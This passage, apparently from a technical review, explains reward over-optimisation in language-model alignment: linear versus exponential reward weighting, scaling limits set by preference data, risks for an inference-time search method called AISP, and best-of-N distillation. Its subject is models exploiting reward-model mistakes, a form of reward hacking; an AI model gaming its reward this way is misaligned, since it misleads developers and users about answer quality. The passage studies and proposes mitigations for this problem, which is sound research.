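Suppose one response in 1,000 scores 10 and the others score zero. With λ = 1, the exponential weights of the reward-tilted distribution give the rare response a probability of 95.7%. With β = 1, the linear weights give it 1.1%. The linear rule therefore avoids most of the damage if the high score is a mistake, but loses most of the benefit if the score is right.

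Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable β, their method matches the best possible rate, and that extra samples can't push its true reward below a guaranteed level. On GSM8K arithmetic problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while their method's accuracy didn't decline. The ideal β depends on the reward model's error and on C, so developers still have to tune it.

They also point out that the reward-tilted distribution can fail to achieve the same guarantee for any choice of λ. Every method that uses the standard objective, including RLHF, DPO and AISP, aims at this exponentially tilted distribution, so even a perfect optimiser could give too much weight to the reward model's mistakes.

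### The limit set by preference data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models to measure how far a reward model can improve responses, given the number of comparisons used to train it. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores, and the proxy reward models had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The team varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts.

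Their theory treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. It shows that no method can gain more than

s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence in nats and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit reflects how selection works. The best of N draws is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, and best-of-N diverges by about log N nats. The second limit arises because M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further divergence can't raise the maximum gain.

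In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A fit to log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55. The pattern also appeared when label noise reversed a third of the choices.

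Aouad and colleagues found nearly the same results when they replaced best-of-N with the reward-tilted distribution, the ideal outcome of RLHF. This suggests that the quality of the reward model limits search and training in similar ways. They didn't train a language model on the reward, though, and the gold scores came from another model instead of people.

### What follows for AISP

AISP's measured divergence of 90.6 nats is far above the second limit for 300,000 comparisons, which would be 13.3 nats even if every response were relevant to every prompt. This alone doesn't show that AISP over-optimises more than best-of-N. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because a change unrelated to the reward can still increase it. AISP's control inputs contain a lot of such noise.

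Gao and colleagues found it better to compare methods by proxy score. At the same proxy score, best-of-N and reinforcement learning had fairly similar gold scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. If AISP behaves like these methods, its higher scores mean that it starts to over-optimise with fewer samples. This would fit the GPT-4 comparisons, where AISP's advantage was smaller than expected from its reward scores.

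The guarantee for best-of-N doesn't apply to AISP, because AISP's later rounds draw from a shifted Gaussian and can multiply a response's probability by far more than the number of samples. Kanai and colleagues observed that the control inputs changed more tokens as the rounds went on, which allowed AISP to produce responses the base model would rarely write. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on these.

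Several changes might help, though the AISP experiments don't show whether any of them reduces over-optimisation. Stopping after fewer rounds is the simplest, and unlike a stronger KL penalty it saves time. AISP could also use linear weights instead of exponential ones. But it returns the highest-scoring response it has found, so this would affect only the search unless AISP also used those weights to choose its final answer. A third option is to score each response with several reward models, put the scores on a common scale, and use the lowest.

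Training has the practical advantage that developers can test a model before release and stop training at the version that people or an independent judge prefer. In RLHF, they can also collect new human judgements during training and update the reward model. AISP runs a new optimisation for every prompt, so a failure may first appear in an answer to a user. But developers can switch AISP off immediately, while a fault in the weights affects every answer until they replace the model.

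### Distilling search into the weights

A developer can also search first and then train the model to imitate the results. BOND (best-of-N distillation), which Pier Giuseppe Sessa and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, aims to train a model whose single response is as good as the best of N responses from the original model.

The distribution that such a model has to learn is simple. If F(y) is the share of the base model's responses that score below y, and ties are rare, best-of-N returns y with a probability of about

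N × F(y)^(N−1) × p(y | x)

With N = 16, a response ranked at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, while one ranked in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The formula is also a reward-tilted distribution, with log F(y) as the reward and λ = 1/(N−1). Best-of-N distillation is therefore a form of KL-regularised training that uses a response's rank instead of its raw score. Rescaling the reward model's scores doesn't change the ranks, so best-of-N distillation doesn't need a new λ for each reward model, as AISP does.

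AISP could supply training data in the same way. A developer could fine-tune the model on AISP's best responses, or pair each one with a lower-scoring response from the same search and train with DPO. At 248 seconds per prompt, running AISP on 10,000 prompts would take about 690 GPU-hours before training began. The developer would run this search only once, and users would no longer have to wait for AISP's slow, sequential rounds.

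AISP's responses may be harder to imitate than those of best-of-N, because the base model would rarely produce some of them. Distillation would also train the base model to produce responses that the reward model mistakenly scored highly, so the developer should have people or a second reward model check the responses before training on them.
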